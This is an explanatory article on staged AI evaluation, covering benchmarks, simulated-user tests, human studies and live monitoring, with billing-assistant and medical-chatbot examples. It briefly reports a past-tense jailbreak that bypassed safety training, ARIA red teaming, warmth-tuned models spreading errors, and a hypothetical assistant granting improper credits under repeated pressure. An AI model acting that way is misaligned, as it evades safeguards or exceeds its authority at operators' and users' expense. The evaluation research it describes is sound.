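# Staged evaluation of AI systems: from benchmarks to dynamic tasks, human signals and deployment monitoring

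## What a staged evaluation pipeline is

A staged evaluation pipeline is a sequence of increasingly realistic tests that an organisation runs on an AI system, starting before release and continuing for as long as people use it. A team first asks the system a fixed set of questions, then gives it tasks that change or respond to what it does, then has people judge its work or try it out, and finally measures its performance in live service. Realistic tests cost more and can hurt someone, so the team saves them for systems that have already done well on cheap, harmless ones. When the team finds a failure in live service that the early tests missed, it rewrites those tests. It also records the exact version of every model, test and scoring program so that readers can tell which system earned each score.

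Several proposals from 2026 follow this structure but divide the sequence at different points. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) goes from tests of the underlying model to tests of the finished product, and ends that second phase with pilots and staged release. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026), which concerns the computing platforms that run language models, has five stages, each defined by a question about the system and the evaluation used to answer it. The four-stage scheme is coarser and sorts tests by the source of their evidence: a fixed list, a responsive task, people's judgement, or live use.

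### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, such as 600 billing questions with one point for each correct amount. *Deployment* means putting a system to real use with its users, and *deployment performance* is how well it does there on a stated measure. Performance depends on the measure because the same assistant can do well on speed and badly on accuracy.

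A *stage* is one kind of test in the sequence. Each stage has its own inputs, measure and cost, and each misses some problems. The *grader* is the person, program or AI model that assigns the score. Graders make mistakes, so a surprising result can come from a problem with the system or with the grader.

The stages are separated by *gates*, which are rules, fixed in advance, for deciding from a stage's results whether to move the system on, hold it, or roll it back to an earlier version. For example, *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes introducing medical AI in four phases. Passing one phase does not authorise the next, and each transition needs acceptance criteria set beforehand, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure and a written account of the risks still open.

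A *versioned artifact* is anything a result depends on, stored under a fixed identifier. The model, the prompt, the test set, the grader and the software environment all count, because changing any of them can change the score.

### A billing assistant in four stages

Suppose an electricity supplier builds an assistant that answers customers' questions about their bills. It can look up an account, explain a charge and issue a small credit. The company and all its figures are invented.

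The team starts with a benchmark. It takes 600 old questions from the company's mailbox, removes the names, and has two billing clerks agree on the right answer to each. A program checks the amount in each of the assistant's replies against the clerks' answer. To pass the gate, a version must get 95% correct. The first version gets 88%, mostly because it misreads bills for customers who changed tariff in the middle of a month. The team rewrites the prompt and stores it as a new version, which gets 96%.

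The next stage uses dynamic tasks, which are tests whose items the team renews or whose course depends on what the system does. A second language model plays the customer inside a sealed copy of the billing system. It complains, changes its story and asks for credits it is not due. There is no longer a single right reply to compare against, so a program checks the account at the end of each conversation. In 1,000 conversations, the assistant issues 70 improper credits. Nearly all come after the simulated customer has asked for the third time, and no item in the benchmark had a third turn.

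The team fixes this and re-runs the benchmark on the new version, since a fix can break something else. It then turns to human signals, meaning evidence about quality that comes from people. Twelve clerks rate 400 transcripts, and 150 recruited customers use the assistant on test accounts. The clerks find the explanations accurate, but when the team asks the customers afterwards what they owe and why, a third of them cannot answer. The earlier stages had measured only whether the explanations were correct, not whether customers could understand them.

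Once its explanations have been shortened, the assistant goes into live service under deployment monitoring, which measures a system's behaviour and effects while people are using it. The team begins with a *shadow* run, in which the assistant receives real questions and the team records its replies without sending them. The assistant then answers 2% of customers, and later 20%. In the fifth week, the government changes an energy rebate, which makes replies that were correct in January wrong by February. The share of rebate customers who contact the company again within a week rises from 11% to 19%. The team sends rebate questions back to human staff and adds 40 of them, with new answers, to the benchmark.

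| Stage | What goes in | What the team measures | Time and money | Harm from a failure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 600 old questions with agreed answers | Share of correct amounts | An afternoon and $40 a run, after two weeks of clerks' time | None | Follow-up questions; anything absent from the old mail |
| Dynamic tasks | 1,000 conversations with a simulated customer | State of the account afterwards; improper credits | Two days and $900 a run, plus building the simulator | None, if the copy really is sealed off | Ways in which real customers differ from simulated ones |
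| Human signals | 400 transcripts; 150 recruited customers | Clerks' ratings; whether customers understood | Three weeks and $30,000 | A confused volunteer | Rare failures; people with real money at stake |
| Deployment monitoring | Live questions | Repeat contacts, reversed credits, complaints | Permanent; about one analyst's salary | Wrong bills for real customers | Customers who give up silently; what would have happened without the assistant |

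Cost and harm explain most of this ordering. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for testing in sequence, which is that it helps diagnose failures. If a model fails a professional task, evaluators can't tell whether it lacks professional knowledge or reasons badly unless they have already tested its reasoning. In practice, the stages overlap. Clerks at the electricity company would keep rating transcripts after launch, and a sensible team would also keep running tests with the simulated customers.

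### Benchmark suites, gradual rollouts and approval tests

A staged pipeline differs from a large benchmark suite, though both produce long tables of scores. Breadth is useful in a suite because a model's result on one dimension is a poor guide to its result on another. Across more than 200 benchmarks, Wang and colleagues report an average correlation of just 0.23 between scores on different dimensions, such as general reasoning and alignment with human preferences. But if a suite contains only fixed questions, adding more of them leaves the same blind spots. Much of the available software has the same limit. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a study of evaluation harnesses (the programs that run such tests), found that only 28.1% of them support interactive evaluation of agents, systems that act over several steps. *Reality Check* (2025) distinguishes benchmarking, which examines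 the model or system, from field testing, which examines what people do when they use it. A field test is also harder to contaminate, because nobody can anticipate what thousands of testers will type.

A gradual rollout, which engineers call a canary release, gives a new version to a few users, then to more if nothing breaks. The billing team did this when it went from 2% of customers to 20%. With a rollout alone, though, customers are the first to encounter every fault, and rare faults can take a long time to find. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, argue that such release methods suit simple web services better than robots, where a new skill may break safety rules or make recovery impossible. They put a simulated robot arm through six rounds of upgrades. Installing each new version directly gave 72.9% task success, but the rate of unsafe activations had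 reached 60% by the last round. Sending each version through validation, a sandbox, a shadow run and a gate lowered task success to 67.4% but resulted in no unsafe activations. The baseline had no staging at all, so the experiment doesn't show how well a careful canary release would have done.

A staged pipeline also differs from a one-time approval test, in which a system passes an examination and goes on sale. That approval becomes less reliable as suppliers update models and users change their habits. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for qualifying AI agents in companies, ties each qualification to a specific versioned chain of evaluation and a specific context of use, so a later release gets a new record and the old verdict does not carry over. One-time approval is still common in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*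 (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Where the idea came from

Medicine also supplies the oldest model for staging. Drug developers test a compound in the laboratory and in animals, then in a small group of volunteers, then in progressively larger groups of patients, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects once the drug is on sale. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) applies this history to AI. Early stages protect vulnerable patients, but they can hardly anticipate side effects in under-tested groups or the uses that doctors find for a drug outside its approved purpose, so monitoring has to follow. Late evidence can also correct early tests. In the paper's example, reports in an FDA incident database revealed medical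 device failures that fell along racial lines, and these informed new guidance on whom developers should include in pre-clinical trials. The analogy is imperfect because a drug is the same molecule in every phase, whereas the billing assistant changed after each of its first three stages, so versioning matters much more in AI.

Web companies arrived at a similar sequence for commercial reasons. Engineers at a search engine or an online shop first score a new ranking formula on records of past clicks, which is quick and harmless. They then show it to a random sample of live visitors and compare them with everyone else. They keep the second step because formulas that score well on old data do not always do well with live visitors. *Validation-driven Deployment* takes the same view of language-model platforms, arguing that in production "live traffic is itself the benchmark" because no recording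 fully matches it.

The closest precedent in AI evaluation is ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began in spring 2024. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), it aimed to close gaps that make it hard to generalise from test results to the real world. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing uses prepared prompts to check claimed capabilities. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. Field testing examines what happens in ordinary use.

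Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. There were three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. The meal planner's prepared prompts asked for Fourth of July hamburgers for a vegetarian, for a coeliac patient and for under $50. Red teamers tried to extract recipes containing forbidden ingredients, and field testers simply planned a meal around their own diets and then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators labelled the resulting conversations, and their labels, together with the human testers' own ratings, went into a risk score from 0 to 10. NIST (2025) published these examples:

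| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In all three rows the combined score equals the highest of the three level scores, and a different level is highest in each row. An evaluator with only the prepared prompts would have seen almost no risk in the trip planner and would have rated the meal planner far worse than it scored in field testing. These are pilot figures. *Branching Out* (2025) explains that the method did not yet account for measurement uncertainty, and that NIST's researchers chose three applications with different tasks so that nobody could rank them.

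ARIA is also not a full pipeline. Its field testers are recruits in a controlled setting, so it has no equivalent of live monitoring. Schwartz and colleagues make clear that NIST sets no pass marks, so ARIA's levels do not work as gates. The programme has since moved towards helping others run their own tests. In March, NIST (2026) described it as a source of resources for organisations evaluating their systems, and in September NIST issued a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft released for comment in August, also offers a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment. Its stages are steps in planning the tests, so they do not match the four kinds of test in the billing example.

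### What advocates claim for staging

All these efforts respond to the complaint that systems do worse in use than their scores suggest. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from the tuning of kernels, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. An AI agent rewrote one kernel so that it ran much faster when tested alone, but installing it made the full model slower. In the isolated test, the kernel had to fetch its data from slow memory each time, but in the full model the preceding step had just left that data in fast memory, so the new version lost its advantage. The researchers still use isolated tests to screen candidates quickly, but they accept a kernel only after measuring it inside the model.

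Proponents of staged pipelines generalise this practice. They claim that staging narrows the benchmark-deployment gap, which is deployment performance minus benchmark performance on the same scale. If they are right, a team that stages its tests and uses late findings to revise its early tests should end up with benchmark scores closer to the performance its users get than a team that goes straight from benchmark to launch.

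The gap between the live score and the benchmark score can narrow because the assistant improves or because the benchmark gets harder. Suppose the electricity company's clerks apply the benchmark's scoring rule to a sample of live replies from the week of the rebate change and find 81% correct, against 96% on the benchmark. The gap is −15 points, where the minus sign means that the assistant does worse in use than on the test. The team could improve the assistant until the live score rises. Or it could add the 40 rebate questions, all of which the current version gets wrong, to the benchmark. The benchmark score would then fall to 90% and the gap would narrow to −9 points, but customers would still be getting the same answers.

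## The gap between benchmark and deployment performance

The electricity supplier's gap could narrow without helping its customers. The word "gap" is also confusing because people who complain that test results don't match performance in use often mean different failures.

### Four kinds of gap

The gap defined so far is a difference in *level*, which makes sense only if benchmark and deployment performance are measured the same way. The supplier's clerks could not have subtracted a benchmark score from a rate of repeat contacts. The level matters most to a team deciding whether a system is good enough to launch.

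A team choosing between systems needs the *ranking*, which can be upside down even when the average level gap is zero. Suppose the supplier tries two models in its assistant:

| | Benchmark | Live use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 84% | −8 |
| Model B | 84% | 92% | +8 |
| Average | 88% | 88% | 0 |

Averaged across the two models, the benchmark scores matched live performance exactly, yet they would have led the supplier to pick Model A when customers do better with Model B. Model B did better in live use than on the benchmark, the reverse of the usual complaint, perhaps because it asks for missing details when a customer writes something vague. The benchmark's tidy questions don't test that skill. If both models had instead lost 20 points in live use, the benchmark would have badly overstated their performance but still shown the supplier which one to buy.

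When a team updates a system, it wants to know the *direction* of change, meaning whether some behaviour will become more or less common. This amounts to ranking the old version against the new, usually on one behaviour at a time, and teams can check the answer even when the test and the live measure have different scales. The billing benchmark score might rise from 94% to 96% while repeat contacts also rise, because the new version writes longer replies and customers stop reading them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, describes a real case in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a developer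 relying only on the benchmarks would have expected no change.

A test can reveal a failure but misrepresent its *prevalence*, the share of interactions in which it occurs. The simulated customers got 70 improper credits in 1,000 conversations, or 7%, nearly all after asking three times. Suppose half of the simulated customers asked three times, while only one real customer in 50 does. The assistant would then give improper credits in about 14% of such conversations, so its live rate would be about 0.28%, and the test would have overstated the problem 25-fold. With a benchmark, it is easier to underestimate a problem. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has only about a 6% chance of appearing in 600 representative questions, but with 50,000 conversations a month it will happen about five times a month.

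### Two senses of narrowing

People who say that staging narrows the gap may mean that evaluation predicts deployment performance more accurately (the *forecast sense*) or that the deployed system itself performs better (the *performance sense*). A pipeline can achieve either without the other. In the forecast sense, narrowing the gap means reducing the forecast error, which is the difference between what a team predicted for live use and what it then measured.

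Suppose the supplier has learned from several releases that live accuracy is 15 points below the benchmark score. Its next version scores 90%, the team predicts 75% in use, and the clerks measure 75%. The forecast error is zero, but the level gap is still −15 points and a quarter of customers get a wrong answer. The team then teaches the assistant to ask for missing details. The benchmark doesn't test this, so the score stays at 90% and the team predicts 75% again, but live accuracy rises to 85%. Customers are better off, although the forecast error is now 10 points. A team that keeps improving its system may therefore have to keep revising how it predicts live accuracy from the benchmark score.

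The performance sense also needs a baseline. An assistant that is right 85% of the time is no improvement if customers could have got 90% right from a leaflet. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) includes a baseline by defining *utility* as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because they used the system. The comparison can be with the same person beforehand, or with how well they would do unaided at the same moment. The paper collects 28 cases in which good test results did not lead to real usefulness, including a hospital model for detecting sepsis that had strong internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Because the collection contains only known failures, it can't show how common such failures are. Few projects that reach live use measure what people would have done without the system.

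### The Oxford medical trial

A randomised trial of medical chatbots by Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), did make the comparison. They recruited 1,298 people online and gave them written medical scenarios. Each participant had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do next, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. A team of physicians had agreed unanimously on the right answers. According to VentureBeat, one scenario concerned a 20-year-old student who develops a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, an important clue, and he has just finished stressful exams, a red herring. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and should go to hospital immediately.

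The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used Google or another search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

Given the full scenario and no human user, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% for the control group, which had no chatbot. When choosing what to do next, the models scored 56.3% alone and their users scored 44.2%. The models' score for naming conditions greatly overstated how well their users would do, and wrongly suggested that a chatbot would help people identify their condition.

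The team also tried a cheaper substitute for people. They prompted another language model to play the patient, using short messages in plain language, without drawing on medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. That is closer to the human result than 94.9% is, but it would still have supported the wrong decision because it is well above the control group's 47.0%.

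The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons for the failures. First, people didn't know what information the model needed. One participant with a gallstones scenario mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway but not where it hurt, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Second, the models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings. When one participant wrote of "the worst headache ever", coming on suddenly, GPT-4o advised seeking immediate help, but when another wrote of a "terrible headache", the model suggested it was a migraine and recommended a dark room. Third, the replies often mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell them apart.

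However, the participants were acting out a written scenario, not describing their own illness, so in the four-stage scheme this is a test with recruited people, and its 34.5% is only a proxy for deployment performance. Real patients could do better because they know their symptoms without looking them up in a text, or worse because pain may make them describe those symptoms less clearly. The models were state of the art when the researchers ran the trial in late 2024 but are no longer current. Better medical knowledge could hardly raise the 94.9%, but a newer model that asked more questions might do much better with people.

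### Dividing the gap among assumptions

A drop of 61 points, from 95% to 34%, calls for an explanation in parts. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, offer one. A benchmark contains assumptions about use, for example that a question arrives complete and in one message. They write the gap as a sum of what each false assumption contributes:

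R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a

Here R_D is deployment performance, R_B is benchmark performance and Γ_a (gamma) is the contribution of assumption *a*. If every assumption holds, each contribution is about zero and so is the gap. But a gap near zero does not prove that every assumption holds, because contributions of +10 and −10 would cancel out.

Raman and colleagues sort the assumptions by the data that a team needs to test them. *Task assumptions* concern the conversations. A team can test them by collecting prompts and replies from real use and asking whether they come from the same distribution as those in the benchmark. The Oxford trial left plenty of material for this, 1,800 conversations by the count in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026). *Outcome assumptions* concern what happens beyond the conversation, such as whether the user acts on the advice or gets better. No transcript can settle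 those. Applied to the trial, the scheme gives these steps:

| Condition | Accuracy | Points lost | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written scenario, one message | 95% | | |
| Patient-written query, one message | 83% | 12 | Task |
| Patient-written queries, several turns | 64% | 19 | Task |
| The user's own final answer | 34% | 30 | Outcome |

From this, Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half the gap, and that the rest requires experiments with people.

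Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the individual contributions depend on the order of the steps. Suppose accuracy on doctor-written queries over several turns had been 90% (an invented figure). Changing the number of turns first would then lower accuracy by only 5 points, and changing who writes the queries would lower it by 26. The two still add up to 31. Raman and colleagues say that this total for task assumptions stays the same whatever the order, but that is only guaranteed if the user's decision comes last. In the table, users end up with the right answer about 53% as often as the conversations do (34 divided by 64). If that proportion also held for perfect conversations, putting the user's decision first would lower accuracy from 95% to about 50%, a loss of 45 points, and leave only 16 for the task assumptions.

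The right way to split the gap depends on whether the aim is to predict how well patients will do or to help them do better. For prediction, the original order is the useful one, because a benchmark with patient-written queries and several turns would report 64% instead of 95%, closing 31 points of the gap. To help patients do better, a developer could repair the conversations completely, so that they reached 95%. This would raise users from 34% to about 50% if they kept following advice at the same rate. Getting users to take up every correct answer in the existing conversations would raise them to 64%. On these assumptions, improving uptake would help patients more than improving the conversations.

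The 30 points are also suspect because Raman and colleagues got them by subtracting 34 from 64. Their August summary, *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026), attributes all 30 to whether patients act on what the model tells them, but any other difference between the two measurements would also affect the result. The scoring may differ, and the paper doesn't explain how they scored the 83% and the 64%. VentureBeat mentions that 65.7% of the GPT-4o conversations suggested at least one relevant condition, which is close to 64%, but a conversation can pass that test while also suggesting several wrong conditions. A user who then picks a wrong one has not ignored the chatbot. The wrong suggestions would be visible in the transcript, and a stricter test of the conversations could catch them, so some of the 30 points may belong with the task assumptions.

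Raman and colleagues present the sum as a rough way to rank assumptions by importance, and it works well enough for that. They also derive a staged procedure from it. A team first compares the benchmark's assumptions, documented in a proposed form called a BenchmarkCard, with its planned use. It then tests the task assumptions on a small sample of real conversations and fixes what it can before running behavioural studies or a randomised trial of the outcome assumptions that matter most. However, small samples can easily miss a real difference, and Raman and colleagues have so far applied the scheme only retrospectively, to other people's studies.

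Their distinction between conversations and outcomes is better supported than their percentages. They cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which health workers reconsidered their diagnoses after advice from a language model and liked the notes it helped produce, but did not get better at testing the patients who needed it. A trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed 9,691 patients for two weeks to measure their outcomes, which could not be judged from the model's advice alone. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model's help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the model's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

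### The study of 300,000 medical interactions

The best-known statement of the problem is probably in the *International AI Safety Report*, where Bengio and colleagues call it an "evaluation gap" and give three reasons for it. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they claim to measure, for example because a model can use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question. Good scores don't reliably predict behaviour in use. Testers also can't foresee every failure. For example, researchers have got past safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

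Bengio and colleagues argue that scores don't predict behaviour, citing a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses "across more than 300,000 real interactions". This would be strong evidence of a gap, on a far larger scale than the Oxford trial. The reference is to *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, a 2025 paper by Bhimani, Miller and colleagues. It concerns one product, a telephone agent from Hippocratic AI that handles patient education, follow-up calls and administrative tasks and does not diagnose. Across four versions of the agent, 6,234 American nurses and physicians evaluated more than 307,000 calls.

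Those were test calls, not calls with patients in care. In *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, the announcement of its then-latest version, Hippocratic AI describes hiring the clinicians to make 307,038 "test calls" and counts 1.85 million calls to patients separately. A later paper on the same agent, *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), places the evaluation before deployment and gives slightly different totals. The company had worked this way before, when Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024) had nurses play the patients in *Polaris*. The words "Real-World Evaluation" in the title probably explain why the test calls were described as real interactions.

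The clinicians found that the share of correct advice rose steadily, from about 80% in the earliest version to 96.79%, 98.75% and finally 99.38%. Advice that might cause minor harm fell from 1.32% to 0.07%. The rate of potentially severe harm seems to have risen from 0.06% to 0.10% between two versions, even as overall accuracy improved, before falling to zero. With rates this low the rise may be chance, but an average would hide a change like this.

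These are the developer's own figures, and they suggest that a large round of testing with experts can find many faults before launch. They all come from test calls, so they don't measure the gap between benchmark and deployment performance. The company's announcement also reports an average patient satisfaction score of 8.95 out of 10, but that score can't be compared directly with the 99.38% figure.

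## Benchmarks as the first stage

A benchmark score can be useful even if it differs greatly from live performance, because a team mostly uses it to compare versions of its own system. If a new version of the billing assistant gets only 70% of the 600 questions right, the electricity supplier's team can reject it without paying for simulated customers or clerks. Such screening needs only a rough relationship between the score and later performance.

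Fixed questions also help the team find *regressions*, which are questions that an old version got right and a new one gets wrong. Suppose the score on 600 questions slips from 96% to 95% after a change of model. The new version still passes the gate, and the drop could easily be chance. But the team can compare the two versions question by question. If it finds three newly correct answers and nine newly wrong ones, and all nine concern customers who changed tariff mid-month, it has a specific fault to fix. It would probably have missed the fault if it had used new questions for each version.

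*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes a benchmark score as an estimate of how a system would do on more questions of the same kind. The estimate is reliable only if the questions are independent of the system (so nobody trained it on them), drawn separately and at random from one population, and numerous enough. Any claim about how the system performs for customers in live service needs further evidence.

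### Predictive and incremental validity

*Predictive validity* is how well test scores predict a later outcome measured outside the test. Researchers usually express it as a correlation across many systems, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) treats performance in deployment as the outcome for AI agents. Few researchers have deployment data, so most substitute another test that looks more like real work.

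A high correlation can be misleading because strong models tend to do well on everything. A commonsense test might predict success in customer service only because the same models do best at both. *Incremental validity* is how much a test improves a prediction that already uses a general capability score. A team can save money by dropping tests that add nothing to that prediction.

General benchmark scores predict much of how a model scores on benchmarks that imitate paid or agentic work. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks of a public leaderboard, and predicted each of the four work-like benchmarks from the other eleven. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. Release date and model size alone explained 46%. A ranking that mixes old and new models is therefore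 largely a ranking by age, and Zhu advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time. However, the study tested only how well benchmarks predict other benchmarks.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 open models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks and on eight applied tasks that call for similar reasoning but are closer to practical use. In HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The applied tasks included working out what someone wrongly believes, spotting sarcasm and understanding indirect requests. The study also used three tests of grammar, science and mathematics as a proxy for general ability.

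The commonsense scores did not reliably identify the best model for a task. On average, the top three models on a commonsense benchmark and the top three on an applied task shared at most about one model, and a model's rank differed by six places between the two. Reliable positive correlations appeared mostly for false beliefs and for TRIP, a task about whether a series of physical actions makes sense.

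Gevers and Daelemans tested incremental validity in two ways. First, they held model size, family and the control scores constant. None of the correlations remained statistically significant, but with only 23 models, this test could easily have missed a real effect. Second, they fitted a prediction on five model families and tested it on the sixth. Adding commonsense scores raised the explained variation in accuracy from 4% to 45% for TRIP. For false beliefs, the prediction was worse than guessing the average without commonsense scores, but explained 48% of the variation with them. For sarcasm, it was worse than guessing the average either way. The scores may have helped on TRIP and false beliefs because both tasks, like the benchmarks, involve choosing the option that fits a described situation. If so, they are less likely to predict performance in a setting as different as live service.

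Researchers had already produced cleaned-up versions of all four benchmarks, with bad items removed or reworded, but none was reliably better than the originals at predicting performance on the applied tasks. The paraphrased version of WinoGrande, a test of what an ambiguous word refers to, was clearly worse. It correlated with false-belief accuracy at 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Some of the applied tasks are very small (one has 31 items), so noise probably accounts for part of the weak results.

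*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) proposes building predictive validity into the rankings of agents that diagnose and maintain industrial equipment. Each ranking would be checked against three increasingly different sets of tasks. The easiest check uses held-out scenarios from the same mix. A harder one tests whether a ranking based on, for example, chillers and other equipment holds for hydraulic pumps. The hardest changes the requests by rephrasing them, renaming machines, shifting dates or adding irrelevant detail.

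A correlation describes a benchmark across many agents, so it can't rank the agents directly. Patel and colleagues therefore give each agent a score of its own:

PV = α × (average score) − β × (spread of its rank across the three checks) − γ × (spread of its scores across scenarios)

An agent with a slightly lower average but a more stable rank could then place above one with a higher average. They have not yet set the weights α, β and γ or run the study, but they have named results that would prove them wrong, including a correlation of 0.85 or more between the original and new rankings in at least two of the three checks.

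The evidence so far comes mainly from a 149-team contest that ranked entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.69 for planning, based on 20 entries. For execution, the correlation was −0.13, based on 13 entries, and its 95% confidence interval of −0.64 to +0.45 is too wide to show whether the true correlation is positive or negative. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data linking their rankings to outcomes in real plants, such as how often operators override an agent.

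### Choosing among leading models

A correlation measured over strong and weak models together exaggerates how well a benchmark separates the strong ones. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* illustrates it with 668 people who took both main American college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores on the two tests correlated at 0.66, but among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, the correlation was 0.43.

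The size of the drop follows from a formula that Hunter, Schmidt and Le, in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give in an equivalent form:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation over everyone, r′ is the expected correlation within the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of scores in the selected group divided by the standard deviation over everyone. For the high SAT scorers, u was 0.51 and the formula gives an r′ of 0.41, close to the 0.43 observed.

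Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with live performance across all models, and the scores on a team's shortlist spread only 30% as widely. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the denominator is √(1 − 0.64 + 0.64 × 0.09) = √0.4176 ≈ 0.65, so the correlation within the shortlist is about 0.37.

The reason is easier to see by squaring the correlation. A correlation of 0.8 means that benchmark differences account for 64% of the variation in live performance, and other factors account for the remaining 36%. Narrowing the scores to 30% of their original spread multiplies the benchmark's part by 0.3², or 0.09, which reduces it from 64 to about 6 and leaves the other 36 unchanged. The benchmark then accounts for about 6 parts in 42, or 14%, so the new correlation is the square root of 0.14, or about 0.37.

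If scores and live performance both follow bell curves, the higher-scoring of two models performs better in use about 80% of the time across all models, but only 62% of the time within the shortlist. The spread of live performance within the shortlist is still about 65% of the spread across all models, even though the spread of benchmark scores is only 30%. So the team has plenty to gain from choosing well within the shortlist, but the benchmark is little help. It makes more sense to use benchmark scores to draw up the shortlist and later stages to choose from it.

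The formula assumes that the relationship is linear, that scatter is equal at every level, and that the shortlist was chosen by benchmark score. A shortlist chosen by price or reputation needs a different correction. Range restriction also weakens the case Patel and colleagues make from their contest. If two rankings correlated at 0.9 over agents in general, the correlation would fall to about 0.72 among entrants with half the usual spread. A correlation below 0.85 is therefore not strong evidence against a benchmark.

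Range restriction doesn't explain every disagreement among tests. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tools for measuring bias to ten frontier models. Adding six weaker models made several of the tools more consistent with themselves, as range restriction would predict. But the tools still disagreed with one another about how to rank the models, even the six weaker ones, so they are probably measuring different things. *BenchScope* (2026) compared MATH, a set of competition problems, with MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Across a wide range of model sizes, the two correlate at about +0.5, with larger models tending to do better on both. Among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, however, the correlation is −0.68, so those that do well on MATH tend to do badly on MuSR. The formula for range restriction can shrink a correlation but not reverse it,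 so it can't explain this result. For a buyer with a fixed hardware budget, the two separate scores are more useful than their average.

A benchmark built for the decision at hand can do better. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company, and compares its ranking with one based on real company changes. Most models differed by at most one place between the two rankings. The benchmark also ordered pairs of models more accurately than price (67% of pairs correct) or LMArena, a leaderboard based on public votes (60%). However, the model that ranked second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, where the scores from fourth to eighth place were nearly identical.

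### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading systems score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer distinguish between them. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) measures this by dividing the spread of the top five models on an old benchmark by the spread of the top five on a new one. If the leaders are 2 points apart on the old test and 20 on the new, the ratio is 0.1. A harder test can restore the spread if the ceiling was hiding real differences, but not if the models are alike. Saturation matters less for regression testing, because a drop to 90% by an assistant that always scores 99% still shows that something has broken.

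*Contamination* means that test questions or their answers have got into a model's training data, which violates the first of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions. Some of the score is then memory. (A team can cause a milder version of this by tuning its system against the same test over and over.)

Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a report of a bug or a missing feature and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three experts on each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

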